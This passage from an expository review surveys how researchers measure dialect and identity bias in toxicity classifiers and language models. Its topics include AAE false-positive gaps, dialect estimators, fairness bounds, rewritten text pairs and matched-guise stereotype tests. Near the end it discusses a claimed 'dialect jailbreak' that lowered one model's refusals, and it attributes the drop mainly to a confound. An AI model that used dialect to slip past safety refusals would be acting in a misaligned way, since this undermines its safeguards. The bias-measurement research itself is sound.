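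Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem was limited to one or two datasets. Besides the Davidson and Founta datasets, they used one labelled by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, one for which Waseem recruited feminist and anti-racism activists as raters, and a harassment dataset compiled by Jennifer Golbeck and others. They trained a logistic regression on each, using single words and short phrases as features, and applied the five models to 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in the style of AAE ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English.

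| Training data | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (activists) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
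| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The difference between the groups went in the same direction in almost every category, even though the keywords, definitions and raters were very different and some of the raters were activists. The exception was racism, which the models rarely detected, perhaps because most of the racist training examples were anti-Muslim.

The pattern still appears in toxic-bert, an openly available classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. In *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), an independent researcher ran the model on 10,000 tweets that the dialect estimator classed as AAE and 10,000 that it classed as white-aligned. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE tweets and 0.15 for white-aligned tweets. For the model's "identity hate" category, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. The median toxicity score for AAE tweets was only about 0.05, so the average overstates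 the score of a typical AAE tweet. Most AAE tweets would stay up at any ordinary threshold, and the extra removals would come from a minority with high scores.

### Do the groups break the rule equally often?

The main objection to these comparisons is that one group's posts might contain more violations, or more of the words that raters mark as violations. A perfect classifier would then flag that group more often. Several of the comparisons rely on the assumption that the groups don't differ in this way. Sap and colleagues say they assume "a priori" that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Ghimire treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so the "false positive rate" in that benchmark is just the share of tweets above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that different rates of abuse could explain part of their results.

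Some arithmetic shows how large the difference would have to be. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often in two groups, then

difference in flag rates = (share of violations caught − false positive rate) × difference in violation rates

The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so the violation rates must differ by at least as much as the flag rates. The model trained on the Founta dataset flagged 29% of black-aligned tweets as hateful or abusive, compared with 14% of white-aligned ones. If the error rates were equal, at least 15% of the black-aligned tweets would have to be violations, but the Founta raters found only about 4% in a random sample of Twitter. A rate of 15% isn't impossible for a small part of Twitter, especially if the definition of abuse covers profanity expressing strong emotion, but then the flags would be correct only by that definition.

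Labeling the test posts resolves the objection in principle, because the false positive rate is calculated only from acceptable posts. In practice, the calculation leaves out any harmless AAE tweets that raters wrongly marked as offensive, so it covers mainly those that raters found clearly harmless. A high false positive rate among these tweets is more striking, but it isn't the rate for harmless AAE tweets in general.

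Davidson and colleagues tried to answer the objection by comparing only tweets that shared a keyword. They expected a reclaimed slur to be hateful more often when white people used it. As expected, the model trained on the Davidson dataset classified 65% of white-aligned tweets with this word as hate speech, compared with 58% of black-aligned ones, but it classified 42% of the black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 35% of the white-aligned ones. For "b\*tch", the model trained on the Founta dataset classified 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

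That ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because the same model called almost all the remaining tweets with this word abusive. Together, the two categories cover more than 99% of the tweets in each group, so a platform that removed both hateful and abusive posts would have treated the groups almost identically. The test with the reclaimed slur has the same limitation in both datasets. When a keyword is enough to flag a tweet, dialect can change only the category, so the test can't show whether dialect matters for borderline tweets. The sexism models are more informative here because they flagged few tweets with the slur, and they still flagged about 1.5 times as many black-aligned ones.

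The frequencies that Davidson and colleagues report give a rough estimate of how much the two words contribute to the overall gap. The slur appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b\*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. The model trained on the Davidson dataset flagged nearly every tweet with either word, so together they account for at most about 3.3 points of its 13.8-point gap in hateful and offensive labels. The other three quarters of the gap must come from something else, which could be other swearwords or the dialect itself.

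Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, used regression to separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other features, such as swearing. They took 500 tweets, half of them in African American English (AAE), and counted the expressions in each that appear in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE. They also counted swearwords, sexual terms, negations, parts of speech and other features. The regression estimates how a tweet's score changes with one of these counts when the others stay the same.

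Tweets with more African American English (AAE) expressions got higher toxicity scores from Perspective and from the open model Detoxify, even at the same level of swearing. For Perspective, the coefficient was 0.22 for AAE expressions and 0.86 for swearing, with each count rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For Detoxify Unbiased, a version meant to reduce such bias, AAE expressions had no significant effect in tweets, but they did raise scores in transcripts of YouTube film reviews and spoken interviews. Resende and colleagues also repeated their experiments after removing all text with swearwords and found no significant difference in the results.

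The count of expressions is a crude measure of dialect, though. Mainstream tweets contained an average of 1.04 of the listed expressions, compared with 1.49 in AAE tweets. Interviews with white speakers from Ohio contained more of them than interviews with African American speakers (480 per interview against 434). Many of the expressions evidently also occur in ordinary English. The regression makes it less likely that swearing explains the whole gap, but it can't rule out differences in content that nobody counted.

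The objection does not apply when the right answer is the same for every post. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) tested language identification tools on tweets that were nearly all in English. One popular tool classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Because short texts are harder to identify and tweet length differed between the groups, they compared tweets of similar length. Twitter's tool recognised 54% of black-aligned tweets of up to five words as English, compared with 74% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets of more than 15 words, it did slightly better on the black-aligned ones. Across four tools, white-aligned tweets were recognised as English more often in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

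Moderation has no definitive set of correct labels. The closest substitute would be to have raters who know African American English label a random sample of each group's posts without seeing the model's scores, then calculate false positive rates from those labels. None of these studies did that. Another way to hold the content constant is to rewrite the same text in a different dialect.

### How the dialect estimator works

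Almost all these comparisons depend on one group estimator, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people had sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the percentages of its residents who were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets to get the user's neighbourhood profile.

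The model then learns four vocabularies, one for each census category, each with a probability for every word. It treats each word in a tweet as drawn from one of the four. At the start nobody knows which words belong where, so the model assigns them provisionally and revises the assignments many times. For each word, it multiplies how common the word currently is in a vocabulary by that vocabulary's expected share of the tweet:

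expected share = (other words in the tweet assigned to the vocabulary + 10 × neighbourhood percentage) / (other words in the tweet + 10)

A word used mainly in Black neighbourhoods gradually becomes part of the African American vocabulary. A tweet from such a neighbourhood can still count as white-aligned because of its words, and one person can write in both styles.

The vocabularies match what linguists know about AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and found that 30 were more typical of the African American vocabulary. The use of "be" to mark a habit, as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones.

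An estimator output of 0.8 means that the model attributes 80% of a tweet's words to the African American vocabulary, not that the author has an 80% chance of being Black. Blodgett and O'Connor hesitate to call the resulting collections "AAE" and "Standard American English", because the vocabularies are only correlated with neighbourhoods. The vocabularies may not represent the groups they are named after. The "Asian" one included Spanish and other foreign words, and its use correlated only weakly with the share of Asian residents.

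The formula gives location as much weight as ten words of text, so in a short tweet location can outweigh what the author wrote. Ghimire's benchmark counts a tweet containing only "Smh" (short for "shaking my head") as AAE, with an estimate of 0.90.

Researchers usually keep only tweets or users with an estimate of at least 0.8 for one vocabulary. This makes the sorting more reliable but discards most of the data. Davidson and colleagues kept about a quarter of the 59.2 million tweets. The people they left out include many who switch between styles, so the comparison is between the two extremes. The gap between average Black and white authors is probably smaller than the measured one.

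### When sorting mistakes shrink or widen the gap

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of group A's acceptable posts and 5% of group B's, a true gap of 15 points. A researcher has no record of the groups and uses an estimator. Of the posts that it sorts into A, 80% really are by A, and of those that it sorts into B, 97% really are by B. If the sorting mistakes have nothing to do with which posts the classifier flags, the measured rates are

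sorted into A: 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 5% = 17.0%

sorted into B: 0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 20% = 5.45%

The measured gap is 11.55 points. Each sorted group contains some posts by authors from the other group, which pulls the two rates together. Under this assumption, the mixing always multiplies the true gap by the same factor, 0.80 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.77. A researcher who knew the two purities could recover the true gap by dividing 11.55 by 0.77.

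The published gaps could be too large as well as too small, because an estimator that infers dialect from text relies on the same words as the classifier. Blodgett and colleagues found disguised profanity such as "axx" and "bxtch" among the spellings most typical of their African American vocabulary. A post containing such a word is more likely to be counted as African American English (AAE) and more likely to be flagged, whoever wrote it.

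Suppose that A wrote 2,200 acceptable posts and B wrote 19,800. The classifier flags 440 of A's and 990 of B's, the same rates as before. The estimator sorts 2,000 posts into A and 20,000 into B, with the same purities as before. The only change is that the estimator is more likely to sort flagged posts into A because of the words they contain. It moves another 100 of each group's flagged posts into A, and moves 100 of that group's unflagged posts from A to B.

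| | Flagged among posts sorted into A | Flagged among posts sorted into B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting unrelated to flags | 340 of 2,000 (17.0%) | 1,090 of 20,000 (5.45%) | 11.55 points |
| Same words affect both | 540 of 2,000 (27.0%) | 890 of 20,000 (4.45%) | 22.55 points |

The true gap is still 15 points, but the measured gap is now about 50% too large instead of 23% too small. The estimator is no less accurate than before, so reporting its accuracy would not reveal the difference. The same mechanism can produce a measured gap when there is no true gap. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of both groups' posts, sorting an extra 25 of A's flagged posts and 100 of B's into A would produce a measured gap of about 7 points.

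Both effects probably occur in the published comparisons. Mistakes that come from location have little to do with a post's wording and should narrow the gap. Mistakes that come from the words can widen the gap, and they matter most when researchers apply the estimator to tweets without a known location. Davidson and colleagues recognise that the words used to estimate race may also be the ones associated with abuse in the training data. Sap and colleagues' comparison by stated race avoids both effects, so its smaller ratio is more trustworthy than the larger ones.

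### Putting bounds on the true gap

A researcher who knows the true group for a small sample can do better than guess the direction of the error. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) calculate two versions of the gap from b, the estimated probability that a post is by group A, and show when the true gap must lie between them. For false positive rates, the calculation uses only acceptable posts.

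The weighted gap counts every post partly towards each group. A post with b = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a post by A and 0.2 of a post by B. The slope comes from a regression of the flags on b and estimates how much the flag rate rises as b goes from 0 to 1. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, with enough data,

weighted gap = true gap − average Cov(flag, group | b) / Var(group)

slope = true gap + average Cov(flag, b | group) / Var(b)

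Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Var is variance. If the classifier flags posts by A more often than other posts with the same b, the weighted gap is too small. If it flags posts with a higher b more often within each group, the slope is too large. When both are true, the weighted gap is a lower bound and the slope is an upper bound. When both covariances are negative, the slope is the lower bound and the weighted gap is the upper bound.

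In the first version of the example, b is 0.80 for posts sorted into A and 0.03 for the rest. The weighted gap is 8.2 points, and the slope is 11.55 / 0.77 = 15 points. The slope equals the true gap because the flags are unrelated to b within each group. In the second version, the bounds fail because the weighted gap (15.9 points) and the slope (29.3 points) are both above the true gap. The small sample with known groups would show why. Among the posts sorted into A, the classifier flags 30% of those that B wrote and 26% of those that A wrote, so the first covariance is negative and the second is positive.

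Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict whether people vote, using records from six southern US states where voters state their race. They estimated race from names and addresses for 150,000 people in each state and used the true race of only 1,500 to check the conditions. With an allowance for sampling error, the bounds contained the true gap every time. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of an earlier method by Nathan Kallus and others, whose bounds often ran from −50 to +50 points, too wide to show which group was worse off.

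Authors' groups are harder to estimate on social media. Many users don't give their real name, and the Blodgett estimator's output isn't a probability of belonging to a group, so researchers would first have to convert it into one using people whose group they know. Estimating groups from names or locations would still have an advantage over using the text, because errors in the estimates would be less related to the words that trigger the classifier.

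An estimator that uses the same text as the classifier can still measure the gap in overall flag rates correctly. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) discusses a result by Jiahao Chen and others on this gap. If the estimator has all the information that the classifier has, and its probabilities are exactly right, the weighted gap equals the true gap. A classifier whose only input is text gives identical posts the same decision, so among those posts the author's group can't be related to the flag. The distortion in the second example arises because the estimator reduces the whole text to two values of b.

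For a perfect estimator to be guaranteed to give the right answer for false positive rates, it must also be true that, among posts with identical text, the author's group is unrelated to whether the post is acceptable. Reclaimed slurs violate this condition because their acceptability can depend on the author's group.

Since no real estimator is perfect, Diana and colleagues train theirs only to be right on average within each set of cases that a classifier might get wrong. A comparison of error rates depends only on those averages, so the estimator doesn't need to identify each person's group accurately. The training still needs some people whose group is known.

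### Why platforms rarely know the groups

Asking users about their race or religion would be the most direct solution, but law and company policy both discourage it. Diana and colleagues note that US law forbids lenders from using race as an input to consumer lending models, and that many large companies choose not to ask customers about it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation without an exception such as explicit consent. The same rule can apply when a platform estimates someone's ethnicity instead of asking.

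A voluntary survey is often the most practical way to get the small sample that bounding requires. Meta has begun surveys that invite people to disclose demographic information, according to Elzayn and colleagues. In 2022 it also agreed to build a system for measuring and reducing racial disparities in who sees its adverts, to settle a lawsuit by the US housing department. The settlement did not cover content moderation. In a survey for moderation, the people most worried about surveillance may be the least willing to answer. If they also write differently from those who do answer, bounds that hold for the volunteers may not hold for everyone else.

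## Changing the dialect or identity in a text and scoring it again

Researchers can have a model score a rewritten pair, which is two versions of a text that have the same meaning but differ in dialect or in the identity they mention. If the rewriting changed nothing else, the dialect or identity must have caused any difference between the scores. Researchers don't need to know who wrote the original text or whether it was acceptable.

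With n pairs, the average effect of the dialect is

average difference = (1/n) × sum of [score of the AAE version − score of the white-aligned version]

Sap and colleagues scored two pairs of phrases with Perspective. The scores differed by 89 points in one pair and 83 in the other, an average of 86. These differences reflect both the dialect and the offensive words in the AAE versions.

An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

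| Post | AAE version | White-aligned version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a referee | 0.84 | 0.62 | +0.22 |
| Joke between friends | 0.35 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Remark about lunch | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Political argument | 0.58 | 0.72 | −0.14 |

The average difference is only 0.05, but the average size of the differences, ignoring sign, is 0.12. At a threshold of 0.8, the complaint stays up in one dialect but not the other, so one pair in four changes outcome. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, recommends checking this "flip rate".

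The differences in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so four pairs are far too few to show that the true average isn't zero. Dividing the average difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size called Cohen's d, here 0.33. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Swapping the identity that a text mentions

Dixon and colleagues tested their Wikipedia classifier on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They made the sentences by putting identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "straight" into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". Because the terms went into the same templates, a difference in scores between terms couldn't come from what people usually say about each group.

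They then compared the false positive rate (FPR) for each term with the rate for all the sentences:

equality difference = sum over terms of |overall FPR − FPR for the term|

To reduce the gaps, the team added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data, chosen to contain the terms that had appeared too often in toxic comments. The sum of the deviations for each term fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help (77.7). These totals are hard to interpret, because the list had 51 terms and a single model can't score above 51. They probably combine the ten models that the team trained for each version. If so, the average deviation per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

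The templates are all in the same plain, mainstream English, so they test how a classifier reacts to a topic, not to an author's way of writing. The later Jigsaw paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* reused them and added 450,000 real comments labelled with the identities they mention. Real comments are more varied, but they don't come in matched versions, so differences in their scores may come from the rest of the text.

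Swapping an identity term can change more than intended, even in a short template. In TensorFlow's tutorial, "I am a lesbian" received a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" received 0.2. The sentences differ in both gender and sexual orientation, so the gap of 0.31 can't be attributed to either one alone.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the method to language models that classify hate speech. They used HateCheck, a public test suite from 2021, and selected 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each group, they calculated

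excess error = average over templates of (error for the group − average error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it concerns women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts a sixth from the sum for each of the other groups.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Extra misses for women, in points |
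|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | no clear difference |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was almost the same for all four models, so it did not show that two of them protected women less well than other groups.

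The models also had to explain their decisions. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech, but treated the same sentence about women as mere personal dislike. By searching the explanations for set phrases, Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but the verdicts don't depend on the explanations being accurate.

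Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't clearly reduce the gap. Hy4's extra misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. Its extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status and the model therefore treated it as unprotected.

Most of the differences between groups on harmless sentences disappeared when the wording was identical. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless HateCheck sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its error rate was 3.6 points higher for Black people (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). Most of its mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

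The four models therefore show much less of the problem that Dixon and colleagues found with harmless identity mentions. But the evidence comes from only 96 short templates, and the models may have seen HateCheck in training because it has been public for years. All four models come from Chinese companies, so the results may not apply to models that American platforms use.

### Swearwords and grammar

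Identity swaps leave the style of a text unchanged, so they can't explain why a classifier flags AAE. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the dialect's vocabulary from its grammar. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, then applied both to 50,000 tweets that the dialect estimator had given an AAE probability of at least 0.9.

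To test vocabulary, they replaced the swearwords in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder synonyms. In one tweet, "her ass" became "her butt".

| Classifier trained on | Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets | All 50,000 AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |
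| Founta | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

When both toxic labels are combined, the share of flagged tweets fell from 99% to 66% for the Davidson model and from 96% to 57% for the Founta model. Both classifiers rely heavily on swearwords, but the experiment has no white-aligned tweets for comparison. If the same replacements would lower the scores of white-aligned tweets just as much, swearwords could still explain a gap between the dialects, but only because AAE tweets contain more of them.

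Many reworded tweets kept their toxic label, which may partly be due to poor rewrites. The team checked 50 by hand and found that only 78% had lost all their swearwords and kept their meaning. If that sample was typical, the Davidson model must have flagged more than half of the successful rewrites, even if it flagged every failed one. The flags on successful rewrites could come from the substitute words (a classifier may also flag "butt"), from heated content or from other features of the dialect.

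For the grammar test, Harris and colleagues sorted the tweets instead of rewriting them. They compiled a list of AAE expressions, such as "finna" (about to) and "he be" (for something he does habitually), and checked whether each tweet contained any. The Davidson model labelled 28.3% of tweets with a listed auxiliary verb offensive, almost the same as the 28.5% for the full collection. Results for the other categories of expression were similar, although one category contained only 138 tweets.

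Harris and colleagues concluded that grammar appears to have little impact, but the comparison doesn't really support this because the full collection was also AAE. Tweets without a listed expression may have other AAE grammar, which could have raised scores on both sides of the comparison. The list also includes "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in casual English generally, and a few entries that contain a slur or swearword. A better test would rewrite the grammar and leave the swearwords alone. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing AAE grammar directly with its standard equivalents.

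In *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the vocabulary test, and censored tweets again received fewer toxic labels. The original code wasn't available, and they couldn't recreate the list of replacements exactly. Their results depended heavily on which replacements they used, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

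### What language models associate with a dialect

The best-known experiment on dialect in language models tested what a model associates with the speaker, and is reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the "matched guise" technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They inserted a tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

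They used 2,019 AAE tweets with human translations. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The strength of an association is a paired difference on a logarithmic scale:

association = average of log [P(adjective | AAE version) / P(adjective | white-aligned version)]

A positive value means the model associates the adjective more with the AAE version. The experiment covered 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. None of the prompts in this part mentioned race.

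GPT-3.5 associated AAE most strongly with the adjectives "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans explicitly, its top adjectives were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". GPT-4 showed the same contrast. GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, had negative associations in both tests, so the feedback seems to have improved the models' associations with the group when it was named, but not with its dialect.

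The models also associated AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs and treated them more harshly in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives separate results for translated pairs and for unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

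| Outcome | Translated pairs: AAE / white-aligned | Unrelated tweets: AAE / white-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 67.6% / 59.1% | 70.9% / 68.2% |
| Death sentence for murder | 27.3% / 24.3% | 28.4% / 19.9% |

Holding the meaning fixed widened the gap for convictions from 2.7 to 8.5 points but narrowed the gap for death sentences from 8.5 to 3.0 points. Differences in what people write about can therefore hide or exaggerate an effect of dialect, which is a reason to be cautious about gaps measured on unmatched posts.

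The models described speakers, matched them with jobs and chose verdicts, but none of these tasks involved judging whether a post broke a rule. A model that associates AAE with rudeness might still apply a written policy correctly, especially if the policy concerns threats or slurs. The study's most useful lesson for moderation is that developers who test only how a model reacts to the word "Black" could conclude that it treats Black users well and miss its reaction to the way some of them write.

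### Rating two dialects side by side

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs to three newer models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated the tweets, not their authors, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. In one condition, a model rated each tweet separately, and in the other it rated both versions of a tweet together.

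When the models rated tweets separately, they generally gave the AAE versions lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones. Most differences were small or moderate. The largest were for articulation (Cohen's d of 0.59 to 0.69), incoherence and lack of sophistication, but a moderation policy wouldn't normally forbid inarticulate, incoherent or unsophisticated writing. The differences were smaller for rudeness, which is closer to what a toxicity classifier measures.

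Showing the versions side by side usually widened the gap. For DeepSeek-V3, Cohen's d rose by 52% on average, possibly because the tweets mean the same thing and a model comparing them has little besides dialect to distinguish them. Moderators usually judge posts one at a time, so the separate ratings are more relevant to ordinary removals. The side-by-side result matters more if a platform has a model rank posts against each other to decide which to review first. A researcher who puts both versions in one prompt may overestimate the effect of dialect on a system that is given only one.

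LLaMA's results show how an average can hide differences between dialects. Its average differences were weak for most traits, but in separate ratings it had the largest differences when Kondapally and colleagues ignored their direction. Some tweets scored higher in AAE and others lower, so the differences partly cancelled out in the average. Ignoring direction has a weakness too, because inconsistent scoring also increases the measured difference. Kondapally and colleagues reduced this problem by running each rating five times and taking the most common answer.

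Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This narrowed the average gaps for LLaMA and DeepSeek in separate ratings, but widened them for DeepSeek and GPT in side-by-side ratings. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that explicit mentions of race drew positive associations. But Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people and showed no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and left the tweet in the prompt. A model could describe Black people positively in general and still rate a tweet lower when the prompt labels it as AAE.

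### Dialect against stated race

Haq and Saldías directly compared the two signals, stated identity and dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. They kept each unfinished sentence the same and varied the rest of the user's request. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave no biography but were in AAE, Singaporean English or standard English.

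Qwen never refused, so all the results on refusals come from Gemma. Stating that the user was Black instead of white raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. The comparison is clean because only one word in the request changed. But most of the refusals had little to do with safety. Of 1,743 responses that failed to complete the sentence, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt.

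Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in a dialect nearly eliminates refusals, but removing the user's biography probably explains most of the drop. Gemma evaded 630 requests when they were in standard English with a biography saying the user was Black, 116 when they were in AAE with no biography, and 95 when they were in standard English with no biography. The AAE requests differed from the first group in both dialect and biography, and they produced slightly more evasions than the standard English requests with no biography.

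Of these three 2026 studies, only Wang and Song's tested models on a moderation task, and it changed the identity mentioned, not the dialect. The other two changed the dialect but tested trait ratings and sentence completion. Their results make it plausible that dialect affects a language-model moderator, but they don't measure the effect.

### When a rewrite changes more than the dialect

All these results depend on the two versions differing only in the intended way. Tone is the hardest thing to hold constant, since a milder word can turn an insult into a joke or make a friendly tease sound formal. Harris and colleagues' check of 50 tweets shows that such failures can be common. Some of their rewrites received a worse label than the originals. The Davidson model changed one tweet's label from offensive to hate speech after "people" and "man" replaced two offensive words, although a swearword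 remained in the hashtag.

Researchers usually have reviewers compare the two versions and discard pairs whose meaning differs. For moderation, the reviewers should also judge whether both versions deserve the same decision, ideally without seeing the model's scores. They need to know African American English (AAE), or they may approve a translation that turns an affectionate phrase into an insult.

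Human translators avoid some of the problems of automatic rewriting. Hofmann and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues both used crowd workers' translations of the same set of tweets, so any flaw in the translations affects both studies. The set's creators also chose tweets that the dialect estimator had classed as AAE with 99.9% confidence, so the effect on an average AAE tweet might be smaller.

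A model may also react to a text being a rewrite, which could help explain why Mire and colleagues' reward models penalized AAE produced by software much more consistently than AAE written by people. Researchers can check for this by rewriting in both directions. In Hofmann and colleagues' pairs, the originals were in AAE, so a general preference for originals would have weakened their results.

Language models can rewrite far more text than people can, but may produce a caricature of AAE. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* tested six language models on tasks that included translating between AAE and mainstream English, and found that their performance differed between the two. If a translation adds slang or swearing, a classifier may flag those additions rather than the dialect.

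Haq and Saldías tried to prevent this by changing as little as possible and checking the wording against linguistic guides. Their AAE request still began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which some AAE speakers might find exaggerated. They acknowledge that requests from native speakers would have been more natural. The experiment also used the same AAE request for all 2,219 sentences. That many sentences makes the result for that request precise, but doesn't show whether another AAE request would have had the same effect.

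Software with fixed rules gives researchers more control. Hofmann and colleagues used a program called VALUE, which converts only the constructions that have an AAE counterpart. They also tested eight features one at a time, using pairs such as "she finna help" and "she's gonna help". Both versions are informal, so a difference between their scores can't simply reflect a preference for formal English. All eight features triggered the negative stereotypes on average, but to very different degrees. On the study's scale, where 0 means no effect, the habitual "be" scored 0.111, while leaving the "s" off "she sings" scored only 0.013.

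They also tested whether the models were reacting to AAE in particular or to unusual English in general. Appalachian English, which shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, had about half the effect of AAE (0.015 against 0.029), and Indian English had no significant effect. They then randomly changed letters and words in the white-aligned texts. These texts were much harder for the models to predict than AAE, but the models associated them less strongly with the stereotypes. It is therefore unlikely that the models merely penalised text that looked wrong, although they ran these two checks only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

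The wording of the prompt around the text can also affect the results, so Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts for each task. AAE was linked with less prestigious jobs under all nine prompts they used to test job associations.

### Signals that work only together

A researcher who changes one feature at a time can miss the effect of a whole dialect. Suppose each of three dialect expressions multiplies the predicted odds of a violation by 1.5, and a post would score 0.60 without them. One expression raises the score to 0.69, two to 0.77 and all three to 0.84. If a site removes posts that score above 0.8, adding any one expression would not get the post removed, but adding all three would.

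Some signals may have almost no effect separately. Suppose a model gives a post these invented scores:

| | Without the slang word | With the slang word |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grammar | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| AAE grammar | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Starting from the standard version, the slang word adds 0.02 and the grammar adds 0.01. Together they add 0.30. The part that neither explains on its own is the interaction:

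interaction = 0.60 − 0.32 − 0.31 + 0.30 = 0.27

To detect an interaction between two dialect features, a researcher must score all four versions of a text, covering every combination of the features being present or absent. The number of versions doubles with each added feature, so eight features would require 256 versions of every text. Rewriting the whole dialect at once requires fewer versions and captures the combined effect, but doesn't identify which features caused it.

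A compromise is to vary how many features a text contains. Hofmann and colleagues compared sentences with one AAE feature to sentences of similar length with at least three. The average strength of the stereotypes rose by a factor of about 2.4, from 0.029 to 0.069. This is roughly what we would expect if the features' effects added up, so there is no sign of a large interaction. But the result is an average over many combinations of features, and a few could still have a much stronger effect.

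The same problem arises when a dialect appears alongside other information about the author. Haq and Saldías tested requests from users who said they were Black and, separately, requests written in AAE, but did not test the two together. A platform that gives its moderation model a user's profile along with their posts would create that combination.

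## Searching for group information inside the model and removing it

Rewriting a text in a different dialect shows how a model's score responds to dialect. Researchers with access to the model can also examine how it calculates the score. A neural classifier converts a post into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, then calculates the score from those numbers. If the representation contains information about dialect, the score could depend on it.

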